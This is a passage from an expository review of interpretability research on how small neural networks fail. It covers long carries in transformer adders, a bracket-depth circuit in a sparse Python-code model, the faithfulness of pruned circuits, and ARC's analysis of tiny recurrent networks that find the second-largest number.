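Ablating single heads gives good evidence about which head adds the digit pair, but weaker evidence about the two heads that supposedly handle carries. On questions without carries, Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average. The loss rose only from 0.05 to 0.08 for those two heads, but to 3.7 for the remaining head, which is worse than guessing uniformly among ten digits (2.3). This test can't measure what the other two heads contribute when there is a carry. The main evidence about them is that ablating the head assigned to the nearer column did more damage than ablating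 the other, as one would expect if a carry from two columns away rarely matters.

Two parts of the account remain unproven. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP layer works as a lookup table with 60 entries, one for each combination of two possible results from one head, three from another and ten from the last, but they say they haven't confirmed this experimentally. They also didn't work out how the model calculates the top two digits, which it learns faster than the others, so the size of the failing class is uncertain. The rule as they explain it can go wrong only at $A_3$, which accounts for 0.45% of questions. The other 0.9% belong to the class only if the top two digits have the same limit.

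The published losses don't settle the matter either. Quirke and Barez give no separate figure for long carries. In their table of losses by question type, questions that need Use Sum 9 have the lowest loss, below 0.001, although they warn that these figures are not very informative. The loss on $A_3$ is also lower than the rule would suggest. When the hundreds and tens both sum to 9, a model that uses only three columns can't determine whether a carry is coming. Its best prediction is 45% for a carry and 55% for none, which gives a loss of about 0.69. This happens on 1% of uniform questions, so it adds about 0.007 to the average loss, but the reported loss on $A_3$ is 0.003. Enriched data changes this calculation, so the lower loss doesn't clearly contradict the rule. A list of the model's answers to questions like 445+555 would have been a better test.

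### Adding a second layer

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained the one-layer model again and found that it fails on 12,621 questions per million (1.26%). If they drew the test questions uniformly, this is close to the 1.35% calculated above. It is also nearly three times the rate that errors in $A_3$ could explain, so the top two digits probably fail on long carries too. The similar totals don't prove that the model fails on the predicted questions.

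They then tried to fix the model. More examples of long carries made training faster but did not reduce the loss. Increasing the single layer to four or five heads didn't help, and neither did adding steps between the question and the answer. Two layers with two heads each were not enough, and the smallest model that worked had two layers with three heads each.

The second layer's heads can use the first layer's output, so they can build on a carry that the first layer has worked out. A one-layer model can't do this, and the digits it has already written are little help, because it writes the leftmost digits first and carries move from right to left.

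The two-layer models sort each column into one of three states. A digit sum of 10 or more means a definite carry, a sum of 9 means a possible carry, and a lower sum means no carry. A possible carry becomes definite if the column to its right has a definite one. In 445+555, the units have a definite carry, and the tens and hundreds have possible ones. The carry from the units makes the tens carry definite, which in turn makes the hundreds carry definite, so the thousands digit becomes 1. The two-layer models start on this while still reading the second number, whereas the one-layer model does nothing useful until the equals sign.

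The evidence for this mechanism is stronger than for the three-column rule. Quirke and colleagues found that the outputs of some heads fall into three clusters that match the three states. In a revised version of the paper, they copied activations from one question into another and checked that the answer changed as the algorithm predicts. They ran the most thorough of these tests on four models. They have not established that any single head selects the column that decides a carry.

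Quirke and colleagues trained all the models on data in which 60% of the questions had been altered to make difficult cases more common, for example by changing random digits of one number so that more columns summed to 9. The other 40% were random. Both two-layer models for five-digit addition made no errors in a million questions, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.7 per million. Models for six to thirteen digits made at most three errors per million, while a fourteen-digit model made 199 and a fifteen-digit model made 10.

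For the larger models, these figures are weak evidence about the longest carries unless the test questions were also enriched for them. A million uniformly random thirteen-digit questions have only about a one in four chance of including even one carry that passes through seven or more columns, so confidence in those cases has to come from understanding the mechanism.

Subtraction was harder. One five-digit model trained only to subtract failed 3,689 times per million, and a thirteen-digit model trained on both operations failed on 4,164 subtractions per million. An early model also failed when the two numbers were identical, answering −000000 instead of +000000. Only one in a million six-digit questions is of this kind, and Quirke and colleagues raised the share of such questions in the training data to 0.6%.

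### Carries in other models

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division of labour in two-layer models that add three-digit numbers and write all the answer digits at once. The first layer mostly adds the digit pairs. In the second, attention determines where a carried one belongs and the MLP adds it. With that final MLP removed, the models usually left out the carry. When both the units and the tens produced a carry, the tens digit was then right only 1% of the time, and adding 1 to it by hand raised this to 99%.

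Kruthoff trained on a random subset of the possible sums, without enrichment, and the two-layer models still reached perfect accuracy. But all of those sums were below 1,000, so a carry could pass through one column at most, as in 45+55. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a second layer is enough to fix 445+555 without enrichment. Kruthoff reports the same mechanism for four-digit sums, where carries through two columns do occur. Kruthoff's one-layer models were inaccurate and showed no sign of separating sums by whether a carry was due, while Quirke and Barez's one-layer model handled short carries well.

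Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seem to have an even shorter range. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue that such models look only one column ahead. Even 147+255 would then be a problem, because the tens sum to 9 and the carry comes from the units. They tested this with sets of 100 three-digit sums. When the tens summed to 9, Mistral-7B got the hundreds digit right 77% of the time with a carry from the units and 71% without one. Gemma-7B got it right 81% of the time with a carry and 86% without. On all the other sets, both models scored 99% or 100%. A model that can't tell whether a carry is coming would be expected to fail in both cases.

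The models still do better than chance on these sums, so they must get some information from digits further right. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that guessing whenever the tens digits sum to 9 would give 97.4% accuracy on the hundreds digit, close to what they measured. Their calculation treats all 19 possible digit sums as equally likely, but 9 is the most common, at 10% of pairs. Correcting for this lowers the expected accuracy to 95%, while the models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits as a single token, made almost no errors on these sums, but its accuracy dropped sharply on six-digit sums when a long carry crossed from one token into the next. This evidence for the limit comes from targeted tests and from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, rather than from reading the weights.

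Larger models from 2025 also had trouble with carries. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several of them to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits each. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were "close carry" errors, in which a model carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10, where the total includes any incoming carry. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers. In several models, the close carry errors were roughly consistent with an independent chance of error $p$ at each column totaling 9 or 10, so that a sum with $n$ such columns has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of being correct. The errors therefore don't look like the result of a fixed limit on how far a carry can travel.

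## Long lists and stray brackets in a model of Python code

A model that predicts realistic text or code is harder to read than the adders, which did a single task, because each neuron usually connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated computations. To avoid this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections to trace (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). One mechanism they traced counts brackets, and the way it counts implies two kinds of mistake.

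### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A typical one has eight layers and reads up to 256 tokens at a time. After each training step, the training program keeps only the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of 86%. They froze every other component at its average output over the training data. The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those from dense models with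 a similar overall loss. In a dense model, nearly all the weights are non-zero.

### How the model counts brackets

In the bracket task, the model has to finish a Python list. A flat list needs one closing bracket, while a nested list, whose items are lists, needs two at the end of its last row, one to close the row and one to close the whole list. Earlier rows end in a bracket and a comma, which the tokeniser treats as a separate token, so the model mostly has to choose between one closing bracket and two.

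According to Gao and colleagues, the model does this in three steps. First, it detects open brackets. The embedding of the open-bracket token writes to three channels, each a single entry in the vector that passes from layer to layer. An early attention head combines these channels into one value that is high at open brackets.

The same head then averages this detector over the context. Its attention scores are nearly equal for all tokens, so the softmax gives each of the $n$ tokens a weight of about $1/n$. If the detector $d_j$ is 1 when token $j$ is an open bracket and 0 otherwise, and the context contains $o$ open brackets, the head's output is

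$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j = \frac{o}{n}.$$

The head writes this average to a channel that later components use as a measure of nesting depth.

The last step is a threshold. A later head has an attention sink, an extra entry in its softmax that takes up attention but contributes nothing to the output. If only one token competes with the sink, that token's share of the attention is

$$a = \frac{e^{km}}{e^{km} + e^{s}},$$

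where $k$ sets how strongly the depth signal drives attention and $s$ is the sink's score. With invented values of $k = 100$ and $s = 15$, the token gets 0.7% of the attention when the average is 0.10 and 99.3% when it is 0.20. The head is therefore almost completely off below an average of 0.15 and almost completely on above it. When it is on, it raises the score of two closing brackets.

### Two predicted failures

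Attention weights sum to 1, so a head that attends equally to every token can measure the proportion of open brackets but not their number. Suppose a 20-token context with a nested list has two open brackets, and a 10-token context with a flat list has one. Both give an average of 0.10, so the circuit gets the same signal even though the right answers differ, and no threshold would get both right.

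The table applies the invented threshold of 0.15 to four invented contexts.

| Context | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted | Closing brackets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Flat list after a stray open bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | One |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One | Two |

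An unmatched open bracket earlier in the file raises the average and can make a flat list look nested. The signal shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so a long list lowers the average and can make a nested list look flat. This second failure should mainly affect lists with long rows, because rows of two numbers add a new open bracket every five tokens, which keeps the average near 0.20 however long the list is.

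Gao and colleagues tested the first prediction by putting a code comment containing an open bracket above a flat list of five numbers. The model closed the list with two brackets, which is a syntax error in Python. They tested the second by giving the full, unpruned model nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the probability of the right ending fell until the wrong one became more likely, and this decline tracked the strength of the depth signal.

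The signal fell only about threefold, from a little under 0.3 to about 0.1. A list of 70 numbers and their commas is about 140 tokens, so a signal strictly proportional to $1/n$ would fall threefold only if 60 or 70 tokens of other text came before the list. Otherwise, something besides the average must contribute to the channel.

Long nested lists occur in real Python code, and one with 70 elements fits within the model's 256 tokens, so this is probably an in-distribution failure. Gao and colleagues didn't report how common such lists are in the training data or how much loss they add, so we don't know how much the failure matters. A single closing bracket isn't always wrong at the end of such a list, since programmers sometimes put the final bracket on its own line.

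The account has other implications that they don't report testing. It gives closing brackets no role, so a list that opened and closed earlier in the file should raise the average just as a stray bracket does. If the model handles finished lists correctly, which are common in code, the account is incomplete. The two failures should also sometimes cancel out. With the invented threshold, a nested list of 16 tokens has an average of 0.125 and gets the wrong ending. Adding a stray bracket and one other token in front of it would raise the average to 3/18, or 0.167, and correct the ending.

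Gao and colleagues report that dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, though they give no figures. This suggests that forcing the weights to zero did not create the weakness. The dense models may count differently, but averaging is easy for any attention head, so a shared mechanism is plausible. These dense models are about as weak as the sparse one, so the result is little evidence about large dense models.

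An earlier project had also found a transformer using proportions. The model was a three-layer classifier that classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random strings. One of its first-layer heads computed roughly what share of the remaining parentheses were open ones. Later components checked whether that share was exactly half for the whole string and at most half from every later position. This design is less exposed to dilution because the required share for the whole string is half at any length. The model performed poorly on deliberately difficult strings, but the researchers excluded these from their analysis, so they did not explain the inputs on which it failed most.

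### The cost of reading the circuit

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a researcher-day on each. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be efficient enough to compete with the most capable models.

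Finding the bracket circuit also depended on having examples of the task. The circuit for quotation marks has four main components with 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand it without task data. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and another 59 components, which the three-step account leaves out, have 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples, so someone first has to suspect that brackets are worth studying. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

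A second attention layer also writes to the depth channel, and Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit further by treating its contribution as a rescaled copy of the first layer's. The average loss rose by 0.0007 when they made this substitution in the model and by 0.004 when they deleted the contribution, so the copy accounts for about five-sixths of the contribution's effect on the loss.

Automation could reduce the labour. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero and found the tokens whose predictions changed most. They then had a language model write a short Python function to pick out such tokens. The function passes if restoring the weight only where the function applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the function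 applies to no more than half of all positions.

In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 37% of the sampled non-zero weights passed on the text used to write the descriptions, but only 15% passed reliably on ten other samples of text. In Pythia-70m, a dense language model, the figure was 0.4%. So some descriptions hold up on new text of the same kind. However, the tests covered only weights in MLP layers, and the bracket circuit works mainly through attention. The tests also don't show whether a description would hold for an unusual input, such as a very long list.

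### When the simplified model fails and the original doesn't

A pruned circuit can lead to false predictions of failure. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small sparse models on simple stories and largely confirmed that they have smaller circuits than dense models. Drori then pruned them on prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people had opposite genders in every pruning prompt, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's.

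The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and got almost every same-gender prompt wrong. Reading one of those circuits would have led someone to predict a failure that the full model mostly doesn't have.

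Pruning can even produce circuits for tasks that make no sense. Drori set the task of predicting "is" after prompts with a male name and "when" after prompts with a female name, and found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 components, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task. Drori set the removed components to zero instead of their averages and suspects that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism is of the pruning method and doesn't settle whether sparse training is useful. It also matters less for the long-list result, because Gao and colleagues checked that prediction on the unpruned model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also reports that existing methods for finding circuits generalise poorly to unfamiliar data.

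In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found similar mismatches without removing whole components. They trained two-layer transformers on correctly nested strings with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. In the test, the models had to choose the right type of closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back. They were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

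Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the directions along which its keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it often disagreed on new ones, where the original was still right. With eight, it did badly at the unfamiliar nesting depths of 11 and 12, which the original often handled.

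Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues gave all of the attention to the token with the highest score, which requires no training data. The simplified model closely matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes gave the right token the highest score but still answered wrongly because it also attended to other tokens. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would miss some of the original's failures.

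The first kind of mismatch also appeared in four-layer models that predict the next character in Java code. Reducing one head's keys and queries changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The largest effect came from a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. When Friedman and colleagues simplified this head, the model's predictions of repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time in Java but as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because other clues in human-written code often reveal which bracket comes next.

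### Different mechanisms with the same accuracy

Reading one component of the original model also has risks. People usually check nested brackets with a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and match each closing bracket to the latest entry. Some earlier studies found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the latest unmatched bracket. Wen, Liu and colleagues proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) that two-layer transformers can solve the task with very different attention patterns.

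Their proof starts from the fact that a matched pair of brackets should have no effect on later predictions. Let $s(q, x)$ be the second layer's attention score from a closing bracket $q$ to an earlier token $x$. For every matched pair, the difference

$$s(q, x_{\text{open}}) - s(q, x_{\text{close}})$$

must be the same for all closing brackets $q$. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the open bracket then always gets the same multiple of its partner's attention. If it gets twice as much, the pair cancels out as long as the closing bracket writes −2 times what the open bracket writes. Under certain assumptions about the first layer, a network has to meet this condition to predict optimally at every length. Many attention patterns do, including equal attention to every token.

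Averaging over the context needn't cause the long-list failure. In Wen and colleagues' idealised networks, a normalisation step straight after attention removes the overall scale of the output, including the factor $1/n$. The bracket circuit in the Python model fails on long lists because it relies on the size of the average.

Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on bracket strings. Among networks with at least 97% accuracy, attention patterns in the second layer varied widely, and most didn't look like a stack. Someone examining a single head could easily conclude that a network hadn't learned the nesting rule when it had. The balance condition, which is a property of the whole network, was more informative. Networks that came closer to meeting it tended to do better on new strings, and penalizing imbalance during training improved performance on longer ones.

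### Predicting behaviour from attention patterns

Attention patterns can still help predict what a model will do, as they did for the bracket classifiers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. The researchers trained 270 of these classifiers, with one to three layers, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. They tested each one on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, to see whether it followed the counting rule or the nesting rule.

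To make their predictions, the researchers looked for heads that tracked nesting depth on familiar data. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and a negative depth means that a closing bracket has no partner. They counted a head as tracking depth if its attention from the end of the string cleanly separated positions with negative depth from the rest in at least 80% of strings that contained both. Among both two-layer and three-layer models, those with such a head were more likely to reject the badly nested strings. None of the one-layer models had such a head or learned the nesting rule.

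On the new strings, 23% of the depth-tracking heads no longer tracked depth. When the researchers made all attention uniform, some of the models with these heads applied the nesting rule better, which suggests that their attention had been hindering them. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average but often had large effects on the new ones. An ablation test on ordinary data can therefore make a component look unimportant even when it matters a lot on unusual inputs.

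Some one-layer models followed a third rule on the new strings, accepting those that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the rest. This rule would misclassify half of the familiar strings that should be rejected, but the same models classified those strings almost perfectly, so their accuracy on familiar data did not reveal it. The researchers suspect that the models picked up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on the kinds of strings they were trained on. The rule appeared only in models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

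These results describe tendencies across many models, so they can't identify which strings a particular model will get wrong. The model's uncertainty about its answer may do that as well as an analysis of its circuits. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that a language model was more likely to carry its arithmetic ability over to another way of writing a problem if the two formats used overlapping circuits. But the model's uncertainty predicted correctness at least as well as a measure of how strongly a problem engaged the circuit for ordinary numerals. Measuring uncertainty requires no knowledge of the circuit, though it doesn't reveal mistakes that the model makes confidently.

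## Near-ties in small networks that find the second-largest number

Researchers have traced every error of one ten-weight network to its weights. Nobody has done this for the adders or the bracket counter, which are much larger. That ten-weight network comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit working on the theory of AI alignment, released in January 2026. *AlgZoo* contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Positions start at 0, so the answer for 3, 7, 5 is position 2.

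A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each item. These networks start with a hidden state of zero, $h_0 = 0$, and compute

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hi} x_t + W^{hh} h_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh} h_n.$$

$W^{hi}$ feeds in the new number $x_t$, $W^{hh}$ carries over the old hidden state, and $W^{oh}$ turns the final state into one score per position. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. A network with $d$ hidden neurons that reads $n$ numbers has $d + d^2 + nd$ weights, or 10 when both are 2. The test inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

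### Six wedges

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The ten-weight network picks the wrong one about once in 13,000 pairs.

To find out why, ARC first simplified the weights. Doubling everything that goes into a neuron doubles what comes out, so anyone can rescale a neuron and undo the change in the weights that read from it, and the network still computes the same thing. ARC used this freedom to turn the two input weights into +1 and −1. The hidden-to-hidden weights of the trained network then have the form

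$$W^{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} -p & q \\ r & -s \end{pmatrix},$$

where $p$ and $s$ are positive and at most 1, and $q$ and $r$ are at least 1.

If the first number $x_0$ is positive, the two neurons end up holding

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - p x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(r x_0 - x_1).$$

If $x_0$ is negative, $q$ takes the place of $p$ and $s$ takes the place of $r$.

The network's answer depends only on $\Delta$, the score of position 1 minus the score of position 0. The first neuron lowers $\Delta$ by $u$ times its value, and the second raises $\Delta$ by $v$ times its value, where $u$ and $v$ are positive and come from the output weights. $\Delta$ should be negative when $x_1$ is the larger number, because the smaller one is then at position 0.

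A neuron is off when its input is negative. It switches on or off along a straight ray from the origin of the $x_0$–$x_1$ plane, since the network has no constant terms. These rays and the vertical axis cut the plane into six wedges. Within each wedge

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1,$$

with both coefficients positive. The table works them out from the equations above.

| First number | Second number | Neurons on | $a_0$ | $a_1$ |
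|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above $r x_0$ | First | $pu$ | $u$ |
| Positive | Between $p x_0$ and $r x_0$ | Both | $pu + rv$ | $u + v$ |
| Positive | Below $p x_0$ | Second | $rv$ | $v$ |
| Negative | Above $s x_0$ | First | $qu$ | $u$ |
| Negative | Between $q x_0$ and $s x_0$ | Both | $qu + sv$ | $u + v$ |
| Negative | Below $q x_0$ | Second | $sv$ | $v$ |

The network is always correct where only one neuron is on. In the top row, $x_1$ is more than $r$ times $x_0$, so it is the larger number, and the first neuron alone makes $\Delta$ negative, which is the correct sign. Similar reasoning applies to the other three single-neuron wedges.

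The line $x_0 = x_1$ runs through the two wedges where both neurons are on. In those wedges, $\Delta$ always has the right sign only if $a_0 = a_1$. For positive numbers this requires $pu + rv = u + v$, and for negative numbers $qu + sv = u + v$. The network's design enforces neither equation, and the trained weights satisfy them only approximately. In both wedges the coefficients agree to about 1 part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

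### The pairs it gets wrong

Suppose $a_0$ is the larger coefficient by 1 part in 2,048 when both numbers are positive. If the network reads 1.0000 and then 1.0003, the larger coefficient outweighs the difference between the numbers, so $\Delta$ is positive and the network wrongly picks the second number as the smaller. If it reads them in the opposite order, it again picks the second number, which is now correct.

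The error rate follows from an angle. Write $\varepsilon$ for the relative difference between the coefficients. $\Delta$ then changes sign along the line $x_1 = (1 + \varepsilon)x_0$ instead of $x_1 = x_0$, and the angle between these lines is about $\varepsilon/2$. The errors lie in the sliver between them. Positive pairs have one such sliver and negative pairs have another, so together they take up an angle of about $\varepsilon$. A pair of independent normal numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is $2\pi$, so

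$$\text{error rate} \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

In about 1 pair in 6,400, the two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048. On these pairs the network's answer doesn't depend on which number is larger, so it is wrong half the time. The resulting error rate is very close to the rate that ARC measured by running the network. The derivation also shows that the network makes no errors on any other pairs.

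The analysis took a few operations. A random test needs about 39,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and about 1.3 million to estimate the error rate with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

Knowing the cause also makes the failure easy to remove. ARC set the weights by hand to

$$W^{hi} = \begin{pmatrix} +1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & +1 \\ +1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{oh} = \begin{pmatrix} +1 & -1 \\ -1 & +1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

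Now $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ are all 1. The neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$ whatever the signs of the inputs, and the two troublesome wedges disappear. The difference is $\Delta = 2(x_0 - x_1)$, so this network is right on every pair.

Its loss on near-ties is hardly better, though. For 1.0000 and 1.0003 its $\Delta$ is −0.0006, which gives the right answer a probability of 50.015% and a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing to three decimal places. Any network of this design has a $\Delta$ that passes smoothly through zero, so it must give both answers a probability near 50% when the pair is close enough together. Training minimised cross-entropy loss (with a little weight decay), not the number of errors. That may be why the slivers remained, since closing them would have reduced the average loss very little.

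### Grading an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy or loss deduced from its structure without extrapolating from sample runs. Such an estimate can be poor. For example, if a network chooses among ten answers, we can give 10% as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy without looking at its weights. ARC therefore grades estimates, in practice by comparing their squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation.

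Sampling is hard to beat on this measure unless errors are rare. If a network has accuracy $a$, an estimate of $a$ from $n$ random inputs has a mean squared error of $a(1-a)/n$. ARC's largest example in this family has 432 weights and an accuracy of 95.3%, so 10,000 inputs give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes roughly 2,600 multiplications, so the whole test takes about 26 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second.

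A single estimate can also be close by luck. Someone who always answered "95%" would be within 0.3 percentage points for this network, about as close as a sample of 5,000 inputs would typically get. To correct for this, ARC adds enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then averages the squared error over many noisy versions. Using networks trained from different random starts is a better check but takes more compute.

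The other test, surprise accounting, is stricter. It adds up, in bits, how surprising each finding in the explanation is and how surprising the network's accuracy still is given the explanation. A yes-or-no check that could easily have gone either way adds 1 bit, and an agreement to 1 part in $2^{11}$ adds 11 bits. The tally for the ten-weight network is as follows.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
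| Check the signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Check whether each of the 4 hidden-to-hidden weights exceeds 1 in size | 4 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in the 4 single-neuron wedges | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in $2^{11}$ in the other 2 wedges | 22 |
| Accuracy still unexplained | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

Rescaling adds nothing to the total because it works for any weights. ARC says it fully understands a network when the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, which is roughly how much training had to narrow down the possible weights. Nobody knows that number exactly. ARC argues that 40 is plausible here because training probably had to make the coefficients in those two wedges nearly equal. The number can't exceed the bits used to store the weights, which come to 320 if each weight takes up 32.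 So the test can clearly show that an explanation is too long, but deciding that one is short enough takes some judgement.

### Too many pieces

Checking every piece in turn works only because there are six. In the ten-weight network, the sign of the first number creates two pieces, and the second number divides each into three. Every further number divides the existing pieces again, so the count multiplies. If each step after the first only tripled it, a sequence of ten numbers would give $2 \times 3^9 = 39{,}366$ pieces. At 1 bit per piece, checking them all would take 39,366 bits, more than the 13,824 bits that 432 weights take up at 32 bits each. The true number of pieces could be far higher with 16 neurons, since each can be on or off at each of the ten steps. That allows up to $2^{160}$ combinations, although many of these can never occur.

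The three networks that ARC describes show how quickly this becomes a problem.

| | 10 weights | 32 weights | 432 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Numbers in the sequence | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | 100% | 99.99% | 99% |
| Estimate from the weights | Much cheaper than sampling | About as efficient as sampling | None that competes with sampling |

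For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries, where one calculation can cover several pieces that the network treats in nearly the same way. The researchers produced two estimates that exploit different symmetries and use different amounts of computation. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure of this than they are for the smaller one.

Reading the weights is also less useful here, because a random test of 200 sequences would contain about three errors, enough to show that the network makes mistakes.

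### Five neurons out of sixteen

For the 432-weight network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Two of them, numbered 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the other neurons. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

$$N_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(N_2 + N_4), \qquad N_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - N_2 - N_4).$$

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep a running maximum. Suppose $N_2 + N_4$ equals the largest number so far, or 0 if none has been positive. At the next input, neuron 2 is set to that maximum, and neuron 4 is set to the amount by which the new number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. Their sum is then the new maximum. After the inputs 3, 7, 5, neuron 2 is at 7 and neuron 4 is at 0, because 5 did not exceed 7.

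Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same difference, but its maximum leaves out the number just before the latest. Neuron 1's maximum instead leaves out the number two before the latest. These leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest. In 3, 7, 5, leaving out 7 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out 3 or 5 still gives 7.

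ARC used the idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that computes the leave-one-out maximum for all ten positions and reaches 99% accuracy. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and the five that ARC read can supply these maxima for only the last three positions. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The formulas for the five are also approximations, and their errors matter more for more complex neurons. ARC therefore couldn't adequately estimate the trained network's accuracy from its reading, or explain the 4.7% of sequences that the network gets wrong.

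The formulas suggest testing sequences whose second-largest number is negative, because each maximum includes 0 and so can't register such a number. In a sequence of ten, this happens when at most one number is positive, which has a probability of 11 in 1,024, or 1.1%. That is close to the hand-built network's error rate, though the match may be a coincidence. Whether the trained network fails on these sequences depends on its other 11 neurons. Even if it failed on all of them, they would account for less than a quarter of its errors.

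### ARC's open challenge

ARC invited other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network from its weights as efficiently as sampling does, and said it would consider success a major breakthrough. No published method appears to have achieved this.

Two readers soon made partial progress. One found that a simple formula, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest appeared, accounts for 99% of the variation in four of the neurons. This reader didn't know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, which it has to output.

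Keane, the other reader, found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy. The network also seems to encode its answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. When Keane set every number except the largest two to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the errors must involve the other eight numbers. ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, but that an estimate would have to be based on correlations deduced from the weights, not observed in runs. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step, which reduces the network to a linear function for each pair of positions the largest two numbers can occupy. But this calculation tracks only those two numbers, and the network makes no mistakes when the other eight are zero.

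ARC has since concentrated on general methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it concerns networks with random weights, for which ARC already has estimators that beat sampling. Trained networks contain structure that random ones lack. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC published in June 2026, one of its researchers, writing in a personal capacity, admitted that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it in an estimate. The researcher added that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

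### The dispute over full understanding

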